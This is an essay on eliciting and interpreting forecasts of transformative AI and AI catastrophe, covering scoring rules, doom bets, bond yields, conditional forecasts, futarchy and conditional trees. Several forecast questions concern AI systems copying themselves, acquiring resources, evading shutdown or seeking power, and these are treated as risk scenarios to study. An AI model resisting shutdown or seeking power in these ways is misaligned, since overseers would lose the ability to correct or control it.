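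*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) compares scoring rules with promissory notes and with lotteries. Lotteries work best because a forecaster's attitude to risk doesn't affect her report if she can only win a fixed prize or not win it. She reports honestly even if the prize is large, as long as she has no other stake in the event. Laboratory experiments have found that paying in lottery tickets makes people report roughly as if they were indifferent to risk. But if she is risk-averse and has a stake in the event, all three methods can produce a report that differs from her belief. A lottery also gives her little incentive to forecast a world in which its prize, such as a new car, is nearly free.

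The economist Robin Hanson proposed adding an insurance stage before a lottery. Participants first play a game in which they insure themselves against the events in question, before they receive the information the organisers want from them. In equilibrium, they then value a ticket equally whichever event happens, so a proper scoring rule paid in tickets works again. The organisers obtain the probability a participant reaches by updating a shared prior, known to the organisers, on her own information. This is not quite the same as her private belief.

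These are strong assumptions to make about transformative AI. Caplan and Barnett, for example, don't seem to share a prior about growth. Forecasters have also been collecting information about AI for years, so it isn't clear when they could insure themselves before learning anything relevant. Insurance also can't make a prize valuable if nobody is left to spend it.

Another approach is to measure *k* and correct for it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016), in *State-dependent utilities*, proved that a person's choices can reveal how much she values prizes in different states of the world, without assuming that any prize has the same value in every state. The proof requires choices in which an auxiliary experiment settles both the prize and the state. For example, an interviewer might ask a forecaster to imagine a coin toss that decides whether the economy takes off. If she is indifferent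 between 1,000 dollars after a take-off and 100 dollars without one, her *k* is 0.1. But nobody can toss that coin, so nothing rewards her for answering carefully. If the organisers have to trust this answer, they could just as well trust her answer to the original question. Some experimenters do drop the payments and simply ask people for their honest beliefs.

### Bets in which the sceptic pays first

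Bettors have avoided the need for payment in a transformed world by giving the money upfront to the person who predicts the transformation. In January 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky 100 dollars. Yudkowsky owes him 200 dollars, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. If it has, Yudkowsky owes nothing and has already had use of the money. Under the terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still alive on its surface, and another index will replace the official measure of inflation if that measure is retired.

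Greg Colbourn, who has put the chance of doom given human-level AI at about 90 percent, has since made two bets with the same structure. In 2024 Vasco Grilo, who puts the yearly risk of extinction at about one in ten million, gave 10,000 euros to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. Colbourn is to pay back 20,000 euros, adjusted for US inflation, if he or an heir is alive at the end of 2027. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that he had paid Colbourn 250 dollars in return for 500 dollars, again adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030.

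In all three bets the repayment is twice the advance. If the pessimist values a dollar now and a dollar later equally, he breaks even at a 50 percent chance of never having to repay. Allowing for interest lowers that break-even chance. Suppose that, ignoring doom, Yudkowsky values 100 dollars in 2017 the same as 129 dollars in 2030, which is what it would grow to at 2 percent a year above inflation. He then breaks even when 200 dollars times the chance of survival equals 129 dollars, which happens when the chance of doom is 35 percent.

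| Bet | Years | Interest rate implied by doubling | Break-even chance of doom, no interest | At 2% real interest | At 5% real interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 | 5.5% | 50% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 3.7 | 21% | 50% | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | under 4 | at least 19% | 50% | 46% | about 40% |

At a real interest rate of 5.5 percent, the 2017 bet breaks even with no chance of doom, so Caplan described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level.

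The growth question could be restructured in the same way, with the sceptic paying Barnett today and Barnett repaying with interest in 2043 if no take-off had happened. Tournament organisers could build a scoring rule on this idea. A forecaster who reports *r* receives *r* − *r*²/2 dollars today, then repays *r* dollars if the answer turns out to be No and nothing if it is Yes. Her expected gain is *pr* − *r*²/2, which is largest when *r* equals *p* and doesn't depend on *k*. A report of 20 percent earns her 18 cents now against a possible debt of 20 cents. A report of 100 percent earns her 50 cents against a possible debt of a dollar, which is Yudkowsky's bet on a smaller scale.

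This rule depends on charging the right interest on the debt. If the debt carried no interest, a forecaster who believed the probability was 20 percent and discounted the debt at 2 percent a year for 16 years would do best to report 42 percent. The organisers would also have to collect thousands of small debts from people who had spent the money years earlier.

### Is it only a loan?

In a comment on Caplan's 2017 announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, given that the end of the world would cancel his mortgage too. If Yudkowsky could borrow 100 dollars from a bank at 2 percent above inflation, he would owe 129 dollars in 2030 instead of 200, and the end of the world would cancel that debt too. The bank loan would be the better deal however likely doom is. Accepting Caplan's terms is therefore evidence of a belief in doom only if the borrower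 can't get cheaper credit.

Colbourn partly met that condition. Banks had turned him down for a mortgage because his income was irregular. He could still borrow against cryptocurrency at around 10 percent, about half the rate implied by his bet with Grilo, though with no guarantee that the rate would stay there. But he made the bet mainly to get money to PauseAI early and to show in public that he meant what he said.

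The optimist's beliefs are no easier to infer from the bet. If Caplan would otherwise have put his 100 dollars into bonds, the end of the world would have wiped those out too. He therefore comes out ahead whenever the repayment beats the bonds, and his estimate of the chance of doom hardly matters unless he would otherwise have spent the money.

The lender also has to be repaid. One commenter thought that whether both sides would remember to settle in 2030 mattered more than interest rates or the apocalypse. Grilo expected shares to return 5 percent a year after inflation, which would turn 10,000 euros into about 12,000, so he needed at least a 60 percent chance of receiving the 20,000. For him to receive it, humanity has to survive and Colbourn has to be able and willing to pay. These two risks are hard to separate, because a borrower who becomes surer of doom has less reason to set money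 aside for the repayment.

Collateral would protect the lender, but a pessimist who has to lock up 200 dollars to receive 100 has less to spend before the end than if he had refused the bet. Colbourn considered pledging his house, which he could have kept using, but was told that such a contract probably couldn't be enforced. Lenders therefore have to rely on trust, which limits these bets to small sums or to people with a reputation to lose.

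A pessimist can also lose the bet despite being essentially right, if the catastrophe comes two years after he has repaid. Someone else might take the bet partly because she expects money to be worth less to her. Suppose she gives doom a 20 percent chance, an AI boom that makes a dollar worth a tenth as much to her a 40 percent chance, and ordinary life the remaining 40 percent. Ignoring interest, her expected cost of repaying 200 dollars is 200 × (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4), or 88 dollars. She should take the 100 dollars, although her 20 percent chance of doom is well below the 50 percent break-even. Colbourn reasoned partly along these lines, since he expected his riskier investments to more than double if humanity survived.

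Yudkowsky had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one on a Go match and one on the US presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his, so he asked for a bet that Caplan could win only if the world survived. He wrote that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance" on his part.

Caplan overstates what a belief in doom implies when he argues that people who really held it would be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. He adds that he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. Suppose someone divides her savings between the next few years and the time after, at zero interest, and the value of an extra dollar to her is inversely proportional to her spending. She spends half of her savings now if she is sure to survive, and two-thirds if she gives herself a 50 percent chance. That is a noticeable increase, but far from maximal borrowing, because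 she still needs something to live on if she survives.

### Points and reputation

Most forecasting platforms award points and rankings. For them, *k* is the value of a good ranking after the event relative to its value otherwise. It could be tiny if AI systems do all the forecasting by then and nobody cares which human was best in 2030, or large because the few people who foresaw the biggest economic change in history might be famous for it. If being right about a take-off is worth three times as much as being right about its absence, a forecaster who believes the chance of one is 20 percent does best by reporting 43 percent. For extinction, *k* is zero whether the reward is points, money or fame.

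Readers also judge a forecast when they see it, years before it resolves, so a forecaster may gain in reputation immediately by sounding sober to one audience or suitably alarmed to another. No scoring formula changes this reward, which doesn't depend on the outcome. One response is to pay forecasters at once for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This avoids uncertainty about the future value of money but needs a separate justification.

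So a platform's scoring rule doesn't keep forecasters from answering zero when they are asked for the chance of extinction. Those who answer 3 percent may be honest by habit, or may want their answers to look reasonable. Both motives can produce good forecasts, but neither mathematically guarantees them.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Bond investors make the same kind of trade as Caplan and Colbourn, with far more money. The 5.5 percent interest in Yudkowsky's bet can be split into 2 percent ordinary interest and compensation for a yearly extinction risk of about 3.3 percent. If investors thought extinction that likely, they would want similar compensation for lending to a government, so economists have looked to bond prices for a forecast of transformative AI.

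The price of a bond that pays one dollar, adjusted for inflation, in 20 years depends on both how likely investors think a transformed world is and how much they think a dollar would be worth there. If they give that world probability *p* and value a dollar there *k* times as much as they otherwise would, the price is *pk* + 1 − *p* times what it would be without that possibility. This comes to 0.82 if *p* is 20 percent and *k* is 0.1, but also with an 18 percent chance of extinction, where *k* is zero, or a 36 percent chance of a milder boom in which *k* is 0.5. In each case the bond's yield, the annual return to a buyer who holds it to the end, is about one percentage point higher. Investors' *p* therefore can't be worked out from the price without knowing *k*.

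Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the direction at least should be clear. People who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that wealth now, so they save less or borrow more. People who expect to be dead also see little point in saving. Either way lenders become scarce and real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise. The textbook formula, the Ramsey rule, is

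real interest rate = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*,

where *ρ* is impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. A risk of extinction acts like greater impatience. With *ρ* at 1 percent and *σ* at 1, growth of 1 percent gives an interest rate of 2 percent. Growth of 30 percent, the threshold in the growth question, gives 31 percent.

We shouldn't expect a long bond to yield 31 percent today, because investors are unsure whether a boom will come, and it would cover only part of the bond's term. Suppose they see a 20 percent chance of ten years of normal growth followed by ten years at 30 percent, and otherwise expect normal growth throughout. Under the Ramsey figures, with today's spending held fixed, the 20-year rate rises from 2 to about 3.0 percent. A 20 percent chance of extinction after ten years would instead raise it to 3.1 percent.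 A fairly high probability of either outcome therefore raises the rate by only about a point, and the two are almost impossible to tell apart from the rate alone.

The rule also has exceptions, which Chow and colleagues discuss. Greater uncertainty about growth can make people save as a precaution and push rates down. Rates needn't respond to a boom if people care only about how their spending compares with their neighbours', or if new products keep making extra money worth having. Historically, though, higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates across surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries.

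In the blog post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the market was badly underestimating it. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded that March, Halperin was still explaining why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not showing up in interest rates.

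### Why did yields fall when new models came out?

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies how interest rates move when news about AI arrives, rather than their level. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. US Treasury yields fell around these dates, on average by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines began about 10 to 15 trading days before the releases, which is plausible because outsiders often test models early.

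To test whether this could be chance, they drew random dates from the same calendar years 5,000 times. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found a 3.9 percent probability of changes as extreme as those within 15 trading days of a release. Over 30 trading days on either side, the probability was 13 percent, so the longer-lasting fall is less certain.

They then classified each release by how Metaculus's median date for the harder AGI list moved around it. If the date moved earlier, they counted the release as faster progress than expected, and if it moved later, as slower. There were 17 faster releases and 13 slower ones. Yields fell significantly only around the faster ones, with a corrected p-value of 0.007 in the shorter window and 0.04 in the longer one. The pattern held when any single date was dropped, but dropping certain sets of two or three made it statistically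 insignificant.

Good news about AI was associated with lower interest rates, the opposite of what the Ramsey rule suggests. Taken literally, a standard model in which everyone shares the same fortunes implies that the average release either cut expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or cut the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points. Unless their fear rose again between releases, investors would have had to believe the yearly risk was nearly 3 percent before most people had heard of ChatGPT. Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible and look for other explanations.

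They deal directly with worlds in which money is worthless because everybody is dead or has all they want. If investors give such a world probability *z*, an ordinary Treasury bond is worth (1 − *z*)*a* and an inflation-protected one of the same maturity (1 − *z*)*b*, where *a* and *b* are their values if money keeps some worth. Dividing one price by the other removes *z*. This ratio rose around the releases, and the rise was at least marginally significant for maturities of nine years or more. So less fear of extinction or less hope of unlimited plenty can't be the whole explanation, though either could be part of it. The test works only when *k* is exactly zero, because a world in which a dollar keeps even a tenth of its value is already counted in *a* and *b*.

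One rival explanation is that the gains from AI go to people other than those whose demand sets the price of safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) gives the results of a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Owners of risky assets receive the gains, while the people whose demand sets the bond price may lose wages. For them *k* is above one, so they pay more for a bond that will keep its value if they lose their income. The results of such models depend on how the gains are distributed. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca had assumed that wealthier households would control more of the AI workforce. Households then compete to build up wealth beforehand, and one-year rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent.

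The economist Ricardo Caballero's explanation, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, also starts with gains for the rich but doesn't require anyone to become poorer. Wealthy households save a larger share of what they have, so an AI boom that makes them wealthier increases savings. Some of those savings go into safe bonds and push up their price.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, look instead at the borrower, the US government. Faster growth raises its tax revenue much more than its spending, which makes its debt safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion, or about 4 percent, to the value of that debt. They estimate that yields would then fall by 70 basis points in one place in the paper and by 101 in another. Even on the lower figure, the 9-basis-point fall they cite from an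 earlier version of the release data would correspond to only about 0.013 percentage points of extra growth a year. On this reading, investors responded to good news about AI, but not to news of anything close to a transformation.

Some evidence counts against the fiscal explanation. If US debt had become safer, the cost of insuring it against default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in five-year insurance contracts. None of the explanations accounts for why yields fell on faster news but didn't rise on slower news. The Metaculus classification may partly explain this, because news that pushed back the forecast date for one definition of AGI could still have been good news about AI in general. Around the "slower" releases, the forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040 still rose by half a percentage point on average, compared with 1.3 points around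 the faster ones.

Share prices have the same ambiguity. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper mostly generated by an AI system, models investors who buy AI stocks as insurance against AI taking their livelihoods. They would pay a high price even if they thought that was unlikely, because they would need the money most if it happened.

The same bond movements have been used to support opposite conclusions. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title with "No", based on an earlier abstract that linked falling yields to lower expected growth or less fear of catastrophe. The paper's 2026 version concludes that investors may well take transformative AI seriously, because something about these releases moved one of the most liquid markets in the world. These conclusions can't both be right, and yields alone aren't enough to decide between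 them. In the standard model, bond buyers expect slower growth in consumption or less chance of an extreme outcome. In Maresca's model they expect to be poorer in a richer world, while in Caballero's they may expect to be richer themselves. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask bond buyers what they expect to earn and spend if AI advances quickly and if it doesn't.

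## What does a conditional forecast measure, and which conditions are worth asking about?

Researchers would need conditional forecasts to find out what bond buyers expect to earn and spend if AI advances quickly. These forecasts are simple to score, but readers often misunderstand what they measure. It is also hard to find conditions for which a forecast would change anyone's mind.

### Scoring a question that may be void

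Take the Metaculus question on growth after human-level AI, which is void if human-level AI doesn't arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives the condition a probability of *c*, and gives Yes a probability of *p* if the condition occurs. If she reports *r*, her expected Brier score is

*c* × [*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²].

The part in brackets is the expected score on an ordinary question, which is lowest when *r* equals *p*. Multiplying it by *c* doesn't change which report is best, so the rule is still proper.

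The same reasoning removes part of the problem with payment. If human-level AI cuts the value of a dollar to a tenth whether or not fast growth follows, the whole bracket shrinks and her best report stays the same. Her report is skewed only if, once human-level AI exists, a dollar is worth more after one answer than the other.

All this assumes that the forecaster can't affect the condition. An official who could order a pause in AI development, and who earned points only if the pause happened, would have a reason to order it. If a forecaster's published estimate could sway the people who decide, *c* would depend on *r*, and *p* might no longer be her best report.

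An unlikely condition gives a forecaster little reason to make an effort. Suppose the organisers pay 100 dollars times one minus her Brier score, and nothing if the condition isn't met and the question is void. Reporting a probability that is ten percentage points off costs her an expected 50 cents if the condition has a 50 percent chance, but only 2 cents if it has a 2 percent chance. In the second case, the organisers could multiply the prize by 50 and still pay no more on average than for a question certain to count, but they would need up to 5,000 dollars per forecaster in reserve.

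They could also avoid void questions by asking for the probability of the condition and the probability that both the condition and the outcome happen, then dividing the second by the first. Under the Brier score, this weakens the incentive further. If the condition has a 2 percent chance, a 10-percentage-point error in the conditional forecast changes the joint forecast by only 0.2 percentage points, which costs her 0.04 cents.

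Void questions don't help build a track record either. If a forecaster answers ten questions whose conditions are independent and each have a 10 percent chance of being met, there is a 35 percent chance that all ten will be void and she will get no score.

### Why a pause can look dangerous

People who want to compare policies often ask for conditional forecasts in pairs. Karger and colleagues give the example of forecasting US deaths from COVID-19 if the government mandates face masks for at least three months, and if it doesn't. The difference between the two forecasts reflects more than the effect of the mandate, because a government is more likely to mandate masks when many people are dying. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives could therefore honestly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

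The same can happen with AI. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20 percent chance of alarming events, such as an AI system killing many people. She thinks governments would be ten times as likely to pause AI development after such events as without them. She also thinks a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe by 40 percent, whether or not the events had happened.

| | Chance of a pause | Risk with a pause | Risk without a pause |
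|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming events (20% likely) | 50% | 12% | 20% |
| No alarming events (80% likely) | 5% | 1.2% | 2% |
| Her honest conditional forecasts | 14% | 8.9% | 4.1% |
| If governments chose regardless of events | | 3.4% | 5.6% |

Her conditional forecast of the risk is more than twice as high with a pause as without one because alarming events occur in 71 percent of the futures with a pause and only 12 percent of those without one. The difference does not measure the causal effect of a pause. Both rows of totals are correct. Someone who learns that a pause has happened should put the risk at 8.9 percent, while a government deciding whether to impose one now should use the last row.

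Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues collected conditional forecasts in 2023 for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study of people with opposing views. The participants who were worried about AI gave a median risk of existential catastrophe of 9 percent if countries enforced a pause of at least six months by 2030, and about 22 percent if they didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants considered everything the condition would reveal about the world. A world that can enforce an international pause is probably better at managing AI in other ways too, so the difference doesn't show that participants expected the pause itself to cut the risk by more than half. For regulation, Rosenberg and colleagues point out a possible bias in the other direction, because new rules might reduce the risk, but their adoption by 2030 could also be a sign that AI had developed in worrying ways.

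Conditions about transformation can also imply that people are still alive. One worried participant said he would lower his forecast to about 25 percent if humanity survived a year of growth above 15 percent. To him, such growth would mean that very powerful AI existed and hadn't killed everyone that year.

To estimate a policy's causal effect, Karger and colleagues ask forecasters to suppose that it takes effect immediately, with everything else unchanged in the short run. An immediate pause can't be a response to events that haven't happened yet, so our forecaster would answer 3.4 percent. The organisers then compare this with her unconditional forecast of 4.8 percent. The difference of 1.4 points is smaller than the 2.2 points between the two figures in the last row, because her unconditional forecast already includes some chance of a later pause. The policy also has to be immediate because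 a forecaster asked to imagine, for example, a mask mandate a year from now would first have to consider every state the pandemic might be in by then.

The drawback is that we almost never observe the supposed world. If governments don't impose a pause tomorrow, nobody can score the 3.4 percent, which is why Karger and colleagues score forecasters against one another instead. "Everything else unchanged" is also harder to imagine for AI than for masks. A government can order people to wear masks within days, but no existing body could enforce a worldwide pause tomorrow. Each forecaster has to imagine a body that could, and two forecasters may imagine very different ones.

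### Can conditional markets guide decisions?

Robin Hanson has argued since 1999 that organisations could use conditional markets to choose between options. He calls this futarchy when governments do it. A company might open one market on its share price if it fires its chief executive, and another on its share price if it keeps him. Once the company decides, the operator refunds all trades in the market whose condition did not occur.

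In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight objects that such prices don't measure the effect of the decision. Traders might expect a lower share price after a firing because a falling price could get him fired. They might also think that a board hostile enough to fire him would harm the company in other ways. Anders_H had already made the objection in general form in 2015 in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, and Dynomight compared conditional markets to observational studies in 2022 in *Prediction market does not imply causation*.

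The problem remains even if the company promises to do whatever the markets favour. Dynomight uses two coins to show this. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B either always lands heads, with 59 percent probability, or always lands tails. When trading closes, the operator flips the coin with the higher price, pays one dollar per contract on that coin if it lands heads, and refunds everyone who bought contracts on the other coin.

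Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, and traders don't know which. Coin A is the better coin to flip, but a trader should pay more for B if somebody might find out the truth about it before the market closes. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and she will win. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, B won't be flipped, and she will get her money back. Bolton Bailey ran this game with real traders and revealed the truth about B 24 hours before the close. Until then, they bid B far above A.

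Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* accepts that these prices can be biased, but only when information arrives between the price forming and the decision. In Bailey's game, prices were right by the close. Hanson would let people with inside information trade, and would announce decisions shortly before making them so that traders don't have to worry about later news.

Dynomight had already proposed a harder version. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the truth about B comes out. The close and the revelation are equally likely to come first, so the value *v* of a B contract satisfies

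*v* = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41*v*).

This gives about 74 cents, so if the market closes first, the operator flips the worse coin. To address this, Hanson proposes holding a new market before each possible decision date, with waiting as a third option.

Dynomight also proves that no payout formula can solve the problem in general if a low final price cancels the trades. Two traders who disagree only about what would have happened in the cancelled cases expect the same payments from any such formula, so their bids can't reveal the disagreement. In the comments, one critic replied that the bias mainly affects options the market is unlikely to choose. Traders can bid up a doubtful cancer treatment at little risk if they expect a refund unless later scans support it. They lose that protection once their bids could get the treatment chosen, so the market might still pick the best option,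 though the second coin game shows that it can also pick the wrong one.

Hanson's remedies suit a board that decides on a known date. They are much harder to apply to a pause in AI development, which has no set date and would involve several governments. Alarming news could trigger one at any time. Monthly markets would put events in the right order. But the 14 percent chance of a pause, spread over five years, is about 0.25 percent a month, so almost every market would be void, and a ten-point error would cost our forecaster a quarter of a cent on the earlier payment scale. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, but would treat their prices as evidence to weigh sceptically, like observational statistics.

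### Which conditions are informative?

A conditional forecast can be a poor guide to a policy's effect but still a good guide to how worried people should be when they see an event happen. The best conditions for this purpose resolve early, and their answers would change the forecast for a question that resolves late or never.

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5 percent. An earlier event has a 20 percent chance of happening, and the risk is 15 percent if it does and 2.5 percent if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5. Learning the answer would therefore move the forecast up by 10 points or down by 2.5. The expected squared shift is

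0.2 × 0.10² + 0.8 × 0.025² = 0.0025.

This is one measure of the event's value of information, meaning how much a forecaster can expect to learn from finding out whether it happens. It is also the expected improvement in her Brier score, from 0.0475 to 0.0450. Learning whether the catastrophe itself will happen would improve the score by the full 0.0475, so learning about the event provides 5.3 percent of the maximum improvement.

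| Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Expected squared shift | Percent of maximum, Brier | Percent of maximum, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 2.5% | 0.0025 | 5.3% | 10.3% |
| 1% | 50% | 4.5% | 0.0020 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 7% | 3% | 0.0004 | 0.8% | 2.2% |

The event in the second row would raise the risk tenfold, but it is less informative than the first because it will probably never happen. Such events are useful as warning signs but are poor choices for a question meant to inform forecasters by a certain date.

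A low starting forecast also limits how much anyone can expect to learn. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of seeing evidence that would raise their forecast to 1 percent.

### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for conditions that would be informative about the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in population below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees gave their own probability of extinction, then suggested earlier events that were at least 10 percent likely and would change that probability a lot. Most did this for a series of dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. A conditional tree shows these events as forks, with a probability on each branch and a risk of extinction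 at the end of each path.

The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used these answers, plus answers from colleagues standing in for the experts, to shorten the list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, while 11 experts each answered a random selection of them. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25 percent and the experts at 16.8 percent.

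McCaslin and colleagues scored the questions by the logarithmic measure, as a percentage of the maximum. The table shows the five questions that ranked highest among the superforecasters, and two that the experts found far more informative. Some are about alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

| Event and deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
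| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (2050) | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs (2030) | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (2030) | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power (2050) | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts expect cheap pathogens that could threaten extinction to become feasible (2030) | 1.4% | 0.2% |
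| Spending on computing is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention (2070) | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and apparently aligned (2070) | 0.4% | 14.7% |

These rankings are fragile. One superforecaster accounts for most of the 3.6 percent in the second row. That person gave the event a 0.5 percent chance, but would have raised their forecast of extinction risk from 0.1 to 10 percent if the event happened. On average, the other seven would not have changed their forecasts. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

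The last row shows that people can read the same condition differently. Supposing that no aligned general AI existed by 2070 made the experts more worried and the superforecasters slightly less worried, perhaps because the superforecasters pictured a world with no general AI of any kind.

McCaslin and colleagues also compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters (*p* = 0.025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but the result was not statistically significant. This is encouraging for the method as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of the interviews, because the same superforecasters had helped filter the interview questions for informativeness, whereas the researchers chose the platform questions mainly for popularity. The experts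 also rated one platform question, on whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040, above most of the interview questions they saw.

Scores for separate questions can't simply be added up because the events overlap, so seven superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of four leading events. They put the risk at 10.7 times its current level if all four happened and 0.3 times if none did.

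Forecasters often found it hard to keep their answers consistent. Some gave a higher probability to both an earlier event and extinction happening than to extinction overall, until the survey prompted them to revise. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* suggests treating such inconsistencies as information about the forecaster's own beliefs. Someone might start with a risk of 10 percent, think through a related event, and find that her answers imply 13 percent.

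Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the extinction question to the public, along with four of the most informative events and a pair of conditional questions for each. The series runs until 2100. The experts had found questions resolving by 2030 much less informative than later ones, averaging 0.6 percent of the maximum compared with 5.9 percent.

### What would change minds by 2030?

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for near-term events that would matter to people who already disagreed. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. (Confirming such a collapse would take rather longer than most tournaments run.)

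Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and held video calls, where both groups learned to summarise each other's views well. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited policymakers' and the public's growing attention to AI risk.

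The groups and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for informative events. Participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 questions and spent about an hour on each of four others. The table gives each group's median answers for some of the events, all with a 2030 deadline. The medians in a row may come from different people.

| Event | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if Yes / if No | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if Yes / if No |
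|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 17% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 19% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 23% |
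| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 25% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. This makes sense if those people are likely to notice important evidence first, but it doesn't identify that evidence. Economic growth, often discussed in relation to AI, had no value of information for the median member of either group. A growth rate of 4 percent wouldn't have surprised many participants, and they disagreed about what it would mean for the risk.

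The question about dangerous abilities, which named the evaluator now called METR, reduced the disagreement between the groups the most. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with the pair who had the median result, a sceptic at 0.2 percent and a concerned participant at 22.9 percent. If the evaluator found those abilities, the gap would widen from 22.7 to 30.3 points. If it didn't, the gap would narrow to 19.2 points. The sceptic put the probability of a Yes at 15 percent and the concerned participant put it at 31.5 percent, so the researchers used about 22 percent as a compromise. On their logarithmic measure, the answer would close 5.35 percent of the gap, or about 1.2 points. A plain weighted average gives about one point.

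Even this small gain depends on using the compromise probability as the weight. Anyone with consistent beliefs expects new evidence to leave their forecast unchanged on average, because otherwise they should change it now. If we instead use the concerned participant's own 31.5 percent, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. The groups can expect to converge only if a Yes is less likely than she thinks.

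Some answers also reversed depending on the wording or the time available. A reader asked the Forecasting Research Institute why experts in the conditional-trees study thought extinction more than twice as likely after AI shut many people out of ordinary life, even though such a warning might push governments to act. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and added that the concerned group in the other study would worry less after a series of increasingly deadly AI incidents. That was true of the group's hour-long forecasts, where the median risk was 17 percent with such incidents and 23 percent without them. But on the ten-minute version of the question, the median was 37 percent with them and 23 percent without. Someone who saw only one version could misjudge whether the group thought a warning would help.

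Much of the disagreement is about what happens well after 2030. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned. But the median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, and events by 2030 can't reveal much about that difference. The two groups gave fairly similar chances of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned.

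The Forecasting Research Institute expects most of the questions to resolve in 2030. Questions about whether something will happen by then can resolve Yes early, but most can't resolve No until the deadline. Any early results will therefore overrepresent events that happened, and could make the group that expected more of them look more accurate than it is. The question about dangerous abilities would narrow the gap only if it resolved No, which can't happen before the end of 2030.

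## What happens when a published forecast changes the outcome?

Some developers and governments may act on published forecasts about 2030. If a widely read forecast gave AI systems a good chance of being able to evade shutdown by then, developers might add safeguards that make evasion harder. If those safeguards worked, the forecaster would get a worse score because developers had acted on her warning.

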